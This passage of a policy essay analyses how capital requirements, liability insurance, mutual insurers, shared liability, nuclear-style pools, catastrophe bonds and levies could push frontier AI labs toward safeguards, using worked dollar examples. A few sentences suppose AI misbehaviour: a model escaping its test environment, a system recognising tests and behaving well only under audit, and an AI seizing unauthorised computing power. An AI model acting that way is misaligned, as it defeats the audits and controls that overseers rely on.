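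The rival would also gain $1.5 billion a year by persuading the regulator that it had the safeguard when it did not. The weights should therefore depend on facts that inspectors can check without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, such as whether a filter for biological weapons is running on every copy of a model, or how long outside testers took to defeat it. Inspectors would still have to judge roughly how much each safeguard is worth, because if a surcharge were too low, a lab would save money by paying it instead of adding the safeguard.

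Bank regulators use a simple leverage ratio alongside their risk weights, and an AI regulator could likewise combine a flat minimum with surcharges. The minimum would ensure that victims of a moderate accident could collect something even if every risk score was wrong. The surcharges would provide most of the incentive to adopt safeguards, much like a yearly fee for leaving them out.

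## Would such a requirement make labs more careful?

A minimum asset requirement can keep poorly funded companies out of a dangerous business without making the remaining companies any more careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed this by extending the 1986 model of the judgment-proof injurer. People in the model differ in what they own and in what they would gain from a risky activity. The state can see their assets but not how careful they are, and it bars anyone who owns less than a set amount.

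The requirement bars the people who would have taken the least care. Some of them would have taken part even though their activity did more harm than good, but others would have produced a net benefit. Shavell proves that a requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care.

Suppose a start-up's open-weight model would be worth $300 million a year to its users. If the model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $1 billion a year and society is better off without it. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected harm is only $100 million, and barring the start-up costs society $200 million a year.

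The best requirement in this model is always smaller than the possible harm. Someone who can pay for almost all the damage already behaves almost ideally, so barring them prevents very little harm and stops a worthwhile activity. Shavell adds that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a company's victims are its own customers, so the case for one depends on accidents that harm third parties.

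Screening out labs with too few assets would do little to make the leading labs more careful. If Anthropic and Alphabet already own enough to pass, the rule gives them no new reason to take care unless their owners have to put in more money. Shavell excludes that possibility by assuming that assets are fixed, but owners of real companies can add money.

The two-lab example shows how much more money this might take. Suppose the lab could buy three safeguards in turn, each costing $2 billion a year and halving the remaining risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

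| Safeguard | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm prevented | Stake at which the lab buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $5 billion | $400 billion |
| Second | Falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $800 billion |
| Third | Falls from 0.25% to 0.125% | $1.25 billion | $1.6 trillion |

Society wants the first two safeguards but not the third, which costs more than the harm it prevents. Each further halving takes twice as large a stake, so a requirement that secures the first safeguard still leaves the second unbought. A lab whose owners would lose $1.5 trillion in a catastrophe already has reason to buy both. (A costly requirement could even reduce the future profits that make owners cautious, as it can in banking.)

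### When insurance works better than assets

Shavell also considers a rule that lets people make up any shortfall in their assets with liability insurance. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 in damages. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so they face more of the true cost before deciding whether to take part in the activity.

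If the insurer can observe how careful people are, taking more care also lowers their premium. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 but takes $500 off the insured person's premium. In this case the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Companies can usually borrow against their expected profits to pay the premium, so Shavell thinks they should have to insure against the full harm.

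If an insurer can't see how careful its customers are, insurance can make them more careless. A customer with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose in an accident that would bankrupt them anyway.

Shavell gives an example in which this reverses the ranking. Half the people own $50 and half own $20. An accident does $100 of harm, and taking care costs $2.49 and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Care saves the richer people an expected $2.50, so they take it, but it saves the poorer people only $1, so they don't. A $50 asset requirement keeps out the poorer people without changing what the richer people do. An insurance requirement high enough to discourage the poorer people would make the richer people buy cover too. After paying the premium, the richer people would have about $46 to lose, so care would save them only $2.32 and they would stop taking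 it.

The example relies on a one-cent margin, so it shows only that the reversal is possible. For a lab, the ranking depends on what an insurer could see. For example, an insurer would find it much harder to judge whether researchers ignored a warning sign during training than to check a filter.

### Preventing an accident or limiting the damage

In Shavell's model, injurers can change the chance of an accident but not its size, whereas a lab can change both. Testing an AI model before release makes a catastrophe less likely, while a system that detects an attack and cuts off the attackers' access limits the damage. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies precautions that only limit the damage, and finds that injurers take either full care or none.

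Suppose a cut-off system costs $2 billion a year and would reduce the damage from a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion, while the yearly chance stays at 1%. The system would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year. A lab with $100 billion would gain nothing from it, because damages of either size would bankrupt the lab. A lab with $300 billion could pay the $200 billion in full, but it would still save money by going without the system. It would expect to pay $4 billion a year with the system, including $2 billion in damages, and $3 billion without it, because it can't pay more than the $300 billion it has.

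The lab buys the system only if its assets are at least

h(x\*) + x\*/p,

where *h(x\*)* is the harm that remains with proper care, *x\** is the cost of that care and *p* is the chance of an accident. Here that comes to $200 billion plus $2 billion divided by 0.01, or $400 billion. Raising a lab's stake from $100 billion to $300 billion would have no effect on this precaution, and a regulator who required only the $200 billion of harm that a careful lab might cause would set the figure too low.

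Kim and Koh conclude that if careless participants do enough harm, the regulator should admit only those rich enough to take full care. In Shavell's model, the regulator always admits some people who couldn't pay in full. Insurance does at least as well as an asset requirement in Kim and Koh's model, as it does in Shavell's, but Kim and Koh assume that nothing people do affects the chance of an accident, so insurance can't make accidents more frequent.

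A lab that can choose between preventing a catastrophe and limiting its damage may choose the wrong precaution. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that someone who might go bankrupt can abandon damage-limiting measures and spend too much on prevention. The lab with $300 billion would skip the cut-off system and then value each percentage point off the chance of catastrophe at $3 billion. With the system, a percentage point would be worth only $2 billion to society. An inspector might see the lab spending heavily on prevention and miss that it had no way to limit the damage if prevention failed.

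### Why poverty sometimes encourages care

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too much care, because victims can't collect money the injurer has already spent on precautions. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that if the chance of an accident is *p*, a dollar of care costs such an injurer only 1 − *p* dollars, since with probability *p* the dollar would have gone to the victims anyway.

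A dollar spent on care therefore effectively costs the lab 50 cents if an accident has a 50% chance, and 99 cents if it has a 1% chance. In the two-lab example, this discount lowers the stake at which a lab buys the first safeguard from $400 billion to $398 billion. For rare disasters, Beard's effect is too small to make up for a lab's limited assets.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

These models treat a company's boundaries as fixed, but a company can change its boundaries to avoid liability. If a chemical causes cancer twenty years after workers breathe it in, its maker has time to move the dangerous work into a small separate company, which may close before anyone sues.

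Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that large companies were moving dangerous work to small firms. They used data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when changes in liability rules made this more attractive. They link those changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. The pattern fits their explanation, but entry figures alone can't show that large companies created the new firms or sent them their most dangerous work.

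Other studies have more mixed results. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* uses differences between American states' liability laws and finds that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) reports that oil companies used contractors less after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their potential liability. A contractor with little to lose may be so careless that the extra accidents cost the company more than it saves by hiring the contractor.

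A frontier lab could move an experimental model to a thinly funded subsidiary, or license it to a start-up, much faster than a company could relocate a chemical plant, though it would struggle to hand its main product to a shell company unnoticed. A requirement would therefore have to apply to whoever controls a dangerous model, whatever the company's size. Most AI catastrophes would leave less time for such transfers than a slow-developing disease does, but if criminals copied a model's weights, the worst damage might come years later.

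### What bonds did to Texas oil drillers

The closest test of a financial requirement comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. A 2001 law made every operator post a bond or similar guarantee, which the state could use if the operator failed to clean up. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects. The rule took effect for each company when its yearly licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare the output of similar companies in the same month, some already under the rule and others not.

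Boomhower's online appendix gives these estimates. (An orphan well is one that a departing operator leaves for the state to seal, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.)

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease among departing companies | Down 65% |
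| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% with Louisiana as a comparison |

The evidence on departures is strong. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies and had to use statewide totals. With Louisiana as the comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in blowouts is about 5% to 97%.

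The improvement came partly from the screening that Shavell describes. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and that production shifted to larger, more law-abiding companies. Violations by large drillers did not measurably change. Insurers set premiums according to each driller's finances and safety record, so the Texas rule was a test of compulsory insurance at least as much as of money held in reserve.

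Four-fifths of the Texas operators had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, an amount Anthropic now takes in roughly every ten minutes. The largest fifth are more like the leading labs, and the rule did not visibly change their behaviour. The Texas evidence therefore supports a requirement for small developers of dangerous models much better than it supports one for Anthropic or Google.

Texas insurers, unlike those that might cover AI catastrophes, also had many accidents to learn from. Before the law, there was about one blowout a year for every ten active rigs.

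Encouragingly, the Texas rule worked with fairly small sums. A bond can drive out the worst operators even when it is far too small to pay for the damage. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, a company with 100 or more wells posts $250,000, and sealing one well costs $20,000 to $40,000, so the bond pays for sealing 6 to 12 wells. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of sealing orphan wells in 11 of the 13 states it examined.

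Companies also avoided the problem of old wells by selling them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue often pass to companies that also earn little. The wells then produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. A lab might likewise sell an ageing model to a company that couldn't pay for harm caused by its misuse.

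### When richer owners have more to lose

Evidence on larger companies comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts held parents responsible more readily than others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used that difference to compare factories before and after the decision. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries appear to have invested less in pollution control rather than produced more.

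Akey and Appel's result suggests that Alphabet's owners would spend less on safety at Google DeepMind if they could leave victims with claims only against a poor subsidiary. The size of the effect may be different for AI labs, because a factory that neglects its filters saves money and causes some pollution every year, whereas a lab might skip a safeguard for decades before that caused any harm.

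American banks offer a closer test of what happens when owners have more to lose. Until the 1930s, shareholders in most of them had double liability, so if the bank failed they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states with different liability rules during the Great Depression. Banks whose owners had ordinary limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress than those with double liability.

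The neighbouring-state comparison makes this good evidence that owners respond to a larger possible loss. However, *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that double liability was associated with lower risk in calm periods but not during widespread financial distress. Such a rule may therefore restrain owners less when many companies are fighting to survive.

Double liability avoids the main cost of a capital requirement, because nobody has to keep money idle. If the extra liability equalled the market value of their shares, Anthropic's shareholders would have $3 trillion at stake instead of $1.5 trillion. But someone would have to collect the second $1.5 trillion from pension funds and small investors during a national disaster. Shareholders who saw trouble coming could also sell to buyers with no assets to collect. And bank owners had watched other banks fail and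 knew they might have to pay, whereas a lab's owners have never seen an AI catastrophe.

### When nobody would be left to collect

A deposit that a lab's owners lose only if humanity goes extinct gives them no further reason to be careful, however large it is. They would already lose everything they own, including the personal assets that limited liability normally protects. They may still take the risk because they think the chance is tiny, value the prize very highly, or expect a rival to take the same risk if they don't, and a deposit doesn't change any of these reasons.

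The requirement can make a lab more careful only if the lab could lose the money before an extinction. Tan argues that a penalty for launching without a safety certificate could still deter a lab, because the same flaw in a model might cause either a limited disaster or extinction, and preventing the launch prevents both, even though the developer can't know in advance which would happen.

Earlier triggers also require much less money. The example below uses illustrative probabilities to show how large a forfeit would have to be to make the $2 billion safeguard worth buying if the lab had nothing else to lose.

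| What costs the lab its deposit | Yearly chance without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed surprise audit | 50% | 10% | $5 billion |
| A near miss | 5% | 2.5% | $80 billion |
| A $1 trillion catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | $400 billion |
| Extinction | Any | Any | No sum is enough |

The audit needs the smallest deposit because its result depends most on whether the safeguard is missing. But a careful lab would still fail 10% of the time and lose $500 million a year on average, so it would need a way to appeal. A leading lab could easily pay $5 billion from its ordinary cash, so a regulator would gain little by making it lock the money up. Requiring the money in advance matters more for a start-up that couldn't pay the fine later.

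Near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment before staff shut it down, show how safeguards work under real conditions. But the lab may be the only one that knows about them, and an $80 billion penalty gives it an overwhelming reason to keep quiet. The American system for reporting near misses in aviation works partly because it offers pilots some protection from punishment. A regulator could penalise concealment much more heavily than the near miss itself, provided it had inspectors or whistleblowers who might discover the truth. (Courts could also add punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents.)

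A forfeit can also make the lab more dangerous, because once it has lost its $80 billion, it has less to lose from the next accident. The regulator would have to stop the risky work until the owners replaced the money.

Without such penalties, near misses might not slow labs much. In Tan's model, a limited disaster doesn't shrink the prize for finishing first, so the race continues. An extinction-level failure might also come without a near miss. If an AI system recognised tests and behaved well in them, the lab could pass every audit before the failure.

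### A lab about to lose the race

A deposit is least useful when a lab expects a rival to beat it. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion while it keeps pace and would be worth $50 billion if a rival launched a decisive system first. Launching its own system now, without a certificate, would give it a 30% chance of a $1 trillion prize and otherwise leave it worth $50 billion, for an average of $335 billion.

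While the lab is keeping pace with its rival, it does better to wait, even with no deposit. Once it is certain that the rival is about to launch, waiting is worth $50 billion, and launching first is worth $285 billion more on average. A $100 billion deposit that the lab would forfeit for any uncertified launch would not stop it. If the lab would lose the deposit only when its launch caused a catastrophe, and the chance of that was 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $2.85 trillion to deter it.

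So the deposit needed to deter a lab depends on the lab's position in the race, which can change within weeks. A deposit set in calm times would probably be too small when it was needed, and the regulator could hardly collect hundreds of billions of dollars more from a lab that investors had begun to abandon.

Debt can remove any remaining deterrence. Suppose the losing lab has a $50 billion business, a $10 billion deposit and $60 billion of debts. If it waits, its lenders take everything, including the deposit. The shareholders therefore lose nothing by forfeiting the deposit, like the owners of an insolvent thrift gambling on resurrection. Making shareholders liable with their other wealth would restrain them better. In *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, Esty (1998) found that banks under stricter shareholder liability were less likely to move into risky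 assets as their net worth fell.

Inspection has a weakness at the same stage. Tan expects verification of AGI research to slow a race during development but make its final "breakout" stage less stable. Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to break away. In the example, the lab would wait without any deposit if coming second were worth $335 billion instead of $50 billion. A regulator that could cut off the lab's computing power would not need a deposit large enough to outweigh the prize, but it would have to act before the launch.

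## How do insurance, shared liability and levies compare?

A capital requirement relies on owners' fear of losing their money, so it has little effect on managers who believe a catastrophe is almost impossible. Insurance premiums and levies can still influence those managers because someone outside the lab sets the price. Other proposals make rival labs share liability for the damage, or require labs to take precautions instead of charging them for risk.

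The two-lab example provides a common test for all three policies. The safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. A lab that can lose at most $100 billion saves only $0.5 billion a year in expected damages by adopting it. A policy must therefore add $1.5 billion a year to that saving for the lab to break even on the safeguard.

### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

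In December 2025 Trout proposed requiring only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion. Insurers would not be allowed to exclude the dangers they usually leave out, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would pay an annual premium, and after a catastrophe the insurer would pay victims up to the policy's limit.

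Trout would bar labs from using "pure captives", which are insurance companies that insure only their owner. If Google insured its AI through a captive, the money would stay in the same corporate group and no independent insurer would examine the risk.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain customers from such a law. Trout discloses the job in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) and adds that the research predates the job and AIUC did not fund it.

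A fair premium equals the chance of a claim multiplied by the payout. A $2 billion policy against a 1% risk would cost $20 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce that to $10 million. Real premiums would be higher. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. Even if a $2 billion policy cost 10%, or $200 million a year, halving the premium would save the lab only a twentieth of the safeguard's cost.

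A $100 billion policy would also change little. The safeguard would cut the fair premium from $1 billion to $0.5 billion a year. Damages would far exceed the policy, so the lab would still lose its own $100 billion in a catastrophe, and the safeguard would cut that expected loss by another $0.5 billion a year. The total saving of $1 billion a year would be half the safeguard's price. The policy would have to cover $300 billion for the safeguard to break even, and Trout doubts that insurers would willingly offer much more than $500 million.

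Trout's proposal therefore depends less on the premium than on the conditions an insurer can impose. If a lab can't legally operate without insurance, an insurer can refuse to sell it a policy until it installs the safeguard. The safeguard would lower expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $10 million a year, but the insurer would still have a reason to require it because it wouldn't have to pay for it. The ability to refuse a policy gives the insurer much of a regulator's power over the lab, and the government would need to watch how the insurer used it.

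Insurers also pay only what their customers legally owe, so contesting liability can save them as much as preventing harm. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with that of the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every lab might prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Trout favours making labs liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends the same rule for some AI harms.

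Car insurance shows that insurers can improve safety for people who are not their customers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that nearly every American state makes car owners insure against harm to others. The insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. But car insurers can learn from frequent accidents, which AI insurers would not have.

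### The evidence from cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. It hoped insurers would reward good computer security, as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to make customers more secure.

Most cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires to assess security. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Because insurers can't easily tell how good a company's security is, most base the premium on its revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers keep their checks light to avoid losing customers to competitors.

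Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Claims rose so much in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers learned less from those attacks than they could have, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. A victim's lawyer might have used that record in court.

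If AI insurers priced cover the same way, both labs would pay a $1 billion premium for a $100 billion policy, so the careful lab's safeguard would not lower its premium.

Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages labs from expanding recklessly, because it grows with their business. In the example, the premium would cost each lab 2.5% of its revenue. That might reduce sales of a dangerous product, but it would not help the careful lab compete with its rival.

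Insurers could inspect AI labs more closely than they inspect cyber customers, because AI catastrophe insurance would have a few very large customers. Cyber premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $10 million policy brings in $5,000 to $50,000 a year, too little to pay for a deep technical inspection. At the 6% to 10% that Trout expects for AI, a $2 billion policy would bring in $120 million to $200 million a year from each lab. That would pay for a team of engineers, and an insurer would have good reason to hire one, because a single claim could wipe out a decade of premiums. How much the engineers could learn is less certain, since nobody can yet measure how much a safeguard reduces a lab's tail risk.

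The two sides also disagree about how cyber insurance has developed. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require some protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. CSIS counters that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers $3 billion, claims used only 32.4% of premiums. But profits show only that insurers charged enough overall, and Trout concedes that they are little evidence of whether each customer paid the right price.

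### An insurer owned by the labs

Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for AIUC, propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that the labs own their insurer. Such an insurer, called a mutual, would set safety standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. Each lab would pay a premium based on its risk and level of activity. The mutual would pay claims and return any surplus to its members.

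Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* how Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. Wooden houses stood so close together that one owner's carelessness could burn down a neighbour's home. The mutual encouraged members to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

A mutual could also pay for research that no lab would fund alone. For example, a $2 billion project that saves each of five labs $0.5 billion would lose money for any lab that funded it alone, but it would save the five labs $2.5 billion in total. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect peer pressure to help with enforcement too, because every member loses money when one has an accident.

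If the labs won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government force ordinary insurers into a joint pool. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents. But the pool has an advantage with safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, because independent insurers wouldn't pay for the safeguards they required. A mutual's members would have to pay, so they might vote against a safeguard that cost them $2 billion and saved them less.

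Labs are also poor insurers of one another, because a catastrophe at one lab might make it hard for all the members of a mutual insurer to raise the money they had promised. Mutual fire insurance in Philadelphia did not have this problem, since one house burning down did not make all the others lose their value.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which a lab that causes a catastrophe pays what it can and its rivals pay the rest. The proposal follows the American system in which surviving insurers cover claims against one that has failed.

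Suppose five labs have $100 billion each and one causes a $1 trillion loss. Under shared liability, victims would collect $100 billion from that lab and up to $400 billion from the others, recovering up to half their losses instead of a tenth. But one accident would then bankrupt all five labs unless the law limited what each rival owed.

The safeguard would still save the lab that bought it only $0.5 billion a year, but it would also save each of the four rivals $0.5 billion, because they would be less likely to have to pay. The five labs would save $2.5 billion in total, so the rivals would gain by together contributing $1.5 billion towards the safeguard or by agreeing that every lab must have one. With only two labs, the total saving would be $1 billion and neither would have reason to act.

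The scheme therefore needs several wealthy labs that can inspect one another and make a deal. But competitors guard their secrets, and they might worry that an agreement on safety would break antitrust law. Friedman thinks a genuine safety agreement would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

Friedman would set each rival's share according to how risky it is, so that careful labs owe less. But the proposed measures are computing power, model size and AI revenue, none of which changes when a lab installs a safeguard. A lab could reduce its share by shrinking, but taking more care would reduce it only if the formula also included the results of safety inspections.

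Sharing liability could encourage recklessness if a lab expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make that lab spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Friedman would consider an exception for a lab on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, because its collapse might make the world less safe. Many failing labs could claim to be in that position, and an exception would let their owners keep some of the money whose possible loss was supposed to make them careful. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans when an exception is made.

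### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act requires owners of nuclear reactors in the United States to carry insurance and share liability for accidents, and it limits what they can owe. Congress passed the act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors when a single accident could ruin them, and added the shared liability in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the current layers of cover.

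| Who pays after an accident | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the damaged site | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors, at up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion |
| Congress, if it approves more relief | No fixed sum |

The first two layers come to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay for the first layer in advance, an average of $1.1 million a year for a single-reactor site, and for the second only if an accident happens. Above these layers, the act commits Congress only to consider whether more relief is needed, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering everything.

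After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of coverage. No accident has yet tested whether the industry would pay its share of the second layer.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. Trout gives insurers considerable credit for a fall of more than 90% in serious safety incidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings agree fairly well with the government's inspection reports.

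Insurers also seem to have judged the risk of a serious reactor accident better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 analysis of actual incidents was closer to the insurers' figure. This is encouraging for AI, where insurers would also have few accidents to learn from. But premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed.

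Federal inspectors also supervise American reactors closely, and a meltdown destroys a plant that cost its owner billions of dollars. Either of these facts could explain much of the improvement. The act's shared layer gives owners a reason to monitor one another, but it charges a careful operator as much per reactor as a careless one. The government also used to charge operators for its own guarantee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government based those fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce them by running the plant more carefully.

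The limit on liability weakens the financial incentive for safety. If Congress gave AI labs the same $16.3 billion limit, a lab, its rivals and their insurers would together pay no more than that for a $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard would save them only about $80 million a year combined, compared with the $0.5 billion it already saves one lab. Congress could copy the layers for AI, but it would have to make them far larger.

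*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a version for frontier models that combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would pay for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the government would cover the largest ones. Unless the government charged labs for this backing, taxpayers would bear the losses that labs already have least reason to prevent. Trout and colleagues report some evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged people to take more risk.

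### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets have more money than insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposed that labs sell catastrophe bonds to hedge funds and other investors. The investors would put their money into a separate company and could lose some or all of it in a defined AI disaster. The lab would pay them a high annual return for taking that risk.

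An independent index would score each lab's precautions, much as credit ratings score borrowers, and safer labs would pay investors less. AI Frontiers estimates that if investors expected to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, they would demand that 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The lab would then pay 10% to 14% a year.

These high returns would make the safeguard more valuable to the lab. With a 1% risk and a multiple of five, the lab would pay 6% a year without the safeguard and 3% with it. The safeguard would therefore save the lab $15 million a year on a $500 million bond. On a $50 billion bond, it would save $1.5 billion a year, just enough to make it worth buying.

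According to AI Frontiers, the market would be much smaller at first. Five labs paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, perhaps growing to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They add that somebody would still have to inspect the labs, because investors know much less about the danger than the labs do.

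The bond also has to define what counts as a disaster. Payment could depend on a court deciding who was responsible, but victims might then wait years for money. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might not match the harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. That avoids arguments about which lab was to blame, but weakens each lab's reason to prevent its own accidents.

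### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using smaller accidents to charge labs for the risk of catastrophes they could never pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident showed that something much worse could easily have happened. The lab would pay victims before a catastrophe, while it still had money.

Suppose near misses of this kind are fifty times as common as catastrophes, and the lab has a 50% chance of a near miss each year. A catastrophe would leave $900 billion of damages unpaid. A court could add a fiftieth of that, $18 billion, in punitive damages for each near miss. If the safeguard halved the risk of both near misses and catastrophes, it would save the lab an average of $4.5 billion a year in punitive damages and $0.5 billion in ordinary damages. The lab's savings would equal the safeguard's full benefit of $5 billion a year.

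American courts would probably not allow such an award, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At that ratio, punitive damages for a near miss that did $100 million of harm could reach $900 million, and the safeguard would save only $225 million a year in punitive damages.

Trout raises this constitutional problem and doubts that courts could estimate how closely a small accident was related to a large one. Juries might reach very different figures for similar events, and a lab might decide that investing in better lawyers was less risky than investing in better safeguards. Weil's approach would also miss a catastrophe that came without warning, or one whose warnings injured nobody who could sue.

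### A levy on expected harm

Trout's 2024 paper instead proposes that the government insure labs and charge them in advance. Every developer would pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. The fee would depend on how likely each kind of disaster is and how much harm it would do.

If the levy covered the full expected loss, the rival in the two-lab example would pay $10 billion a year. The careful lab would pay $5 billion, because its $2 billion safeguard would cut its levy by $5 billion. The careful lab would spend $7 billion on the safeguard and levy combined, so the rival would need to charge customers 7.5% more to earn the same profit. Without the levy, the rival could charge 5% less.

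It would be safer to leave each lab liable for the $100 billion it could pay and base the levy on the other $900 billion. The safeguard would still save the lab $5 billion, with $4.5 billion in lower fees and $0.5 billion in lower expected damages. The lab would also keep a reason to take precautions that officials couldn't see. It would buy the safeguard even if officials greatly underestimated the risk, as long as the fee reflected more than a third of the true risk.

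However, the fee must fall when a particular lab becomes safer. Trout notes that the American oil spill fund depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, which gives a careful oil company no discount. A fixed levy on computing power would raise money and discourage some training, but it would also give a safer lab no discount.

Trout proposes surveying experts every year, including people at the labs, though a lab's own answers might not count towards its own fee. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 25% of them will put a risk above 1%, and 40% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Under the method's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

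The method has had little testing, as Trout acknowledges, and it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If all the experts share a mistaken belief, honest answers will produce the wrong fee. Trout's sample question covers any AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A safeguard bought by one lab would hardly change the answer, so the experts would need to judge each lab separately and know its precautions.

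Some of the money could pay for safety research. Labs would choose projects to support, and the government would add more when several labs backed the same one. That would direct money to research the labs considered useful, though they might favour work that also improved their products.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies kept the profits. A fee equal to the expected loss would largely answer that objection, because the lab would pay for the risk every year. But labs would lobby to reduce the fee, and American deposit insurance shows that a government can charge too little for a long time.

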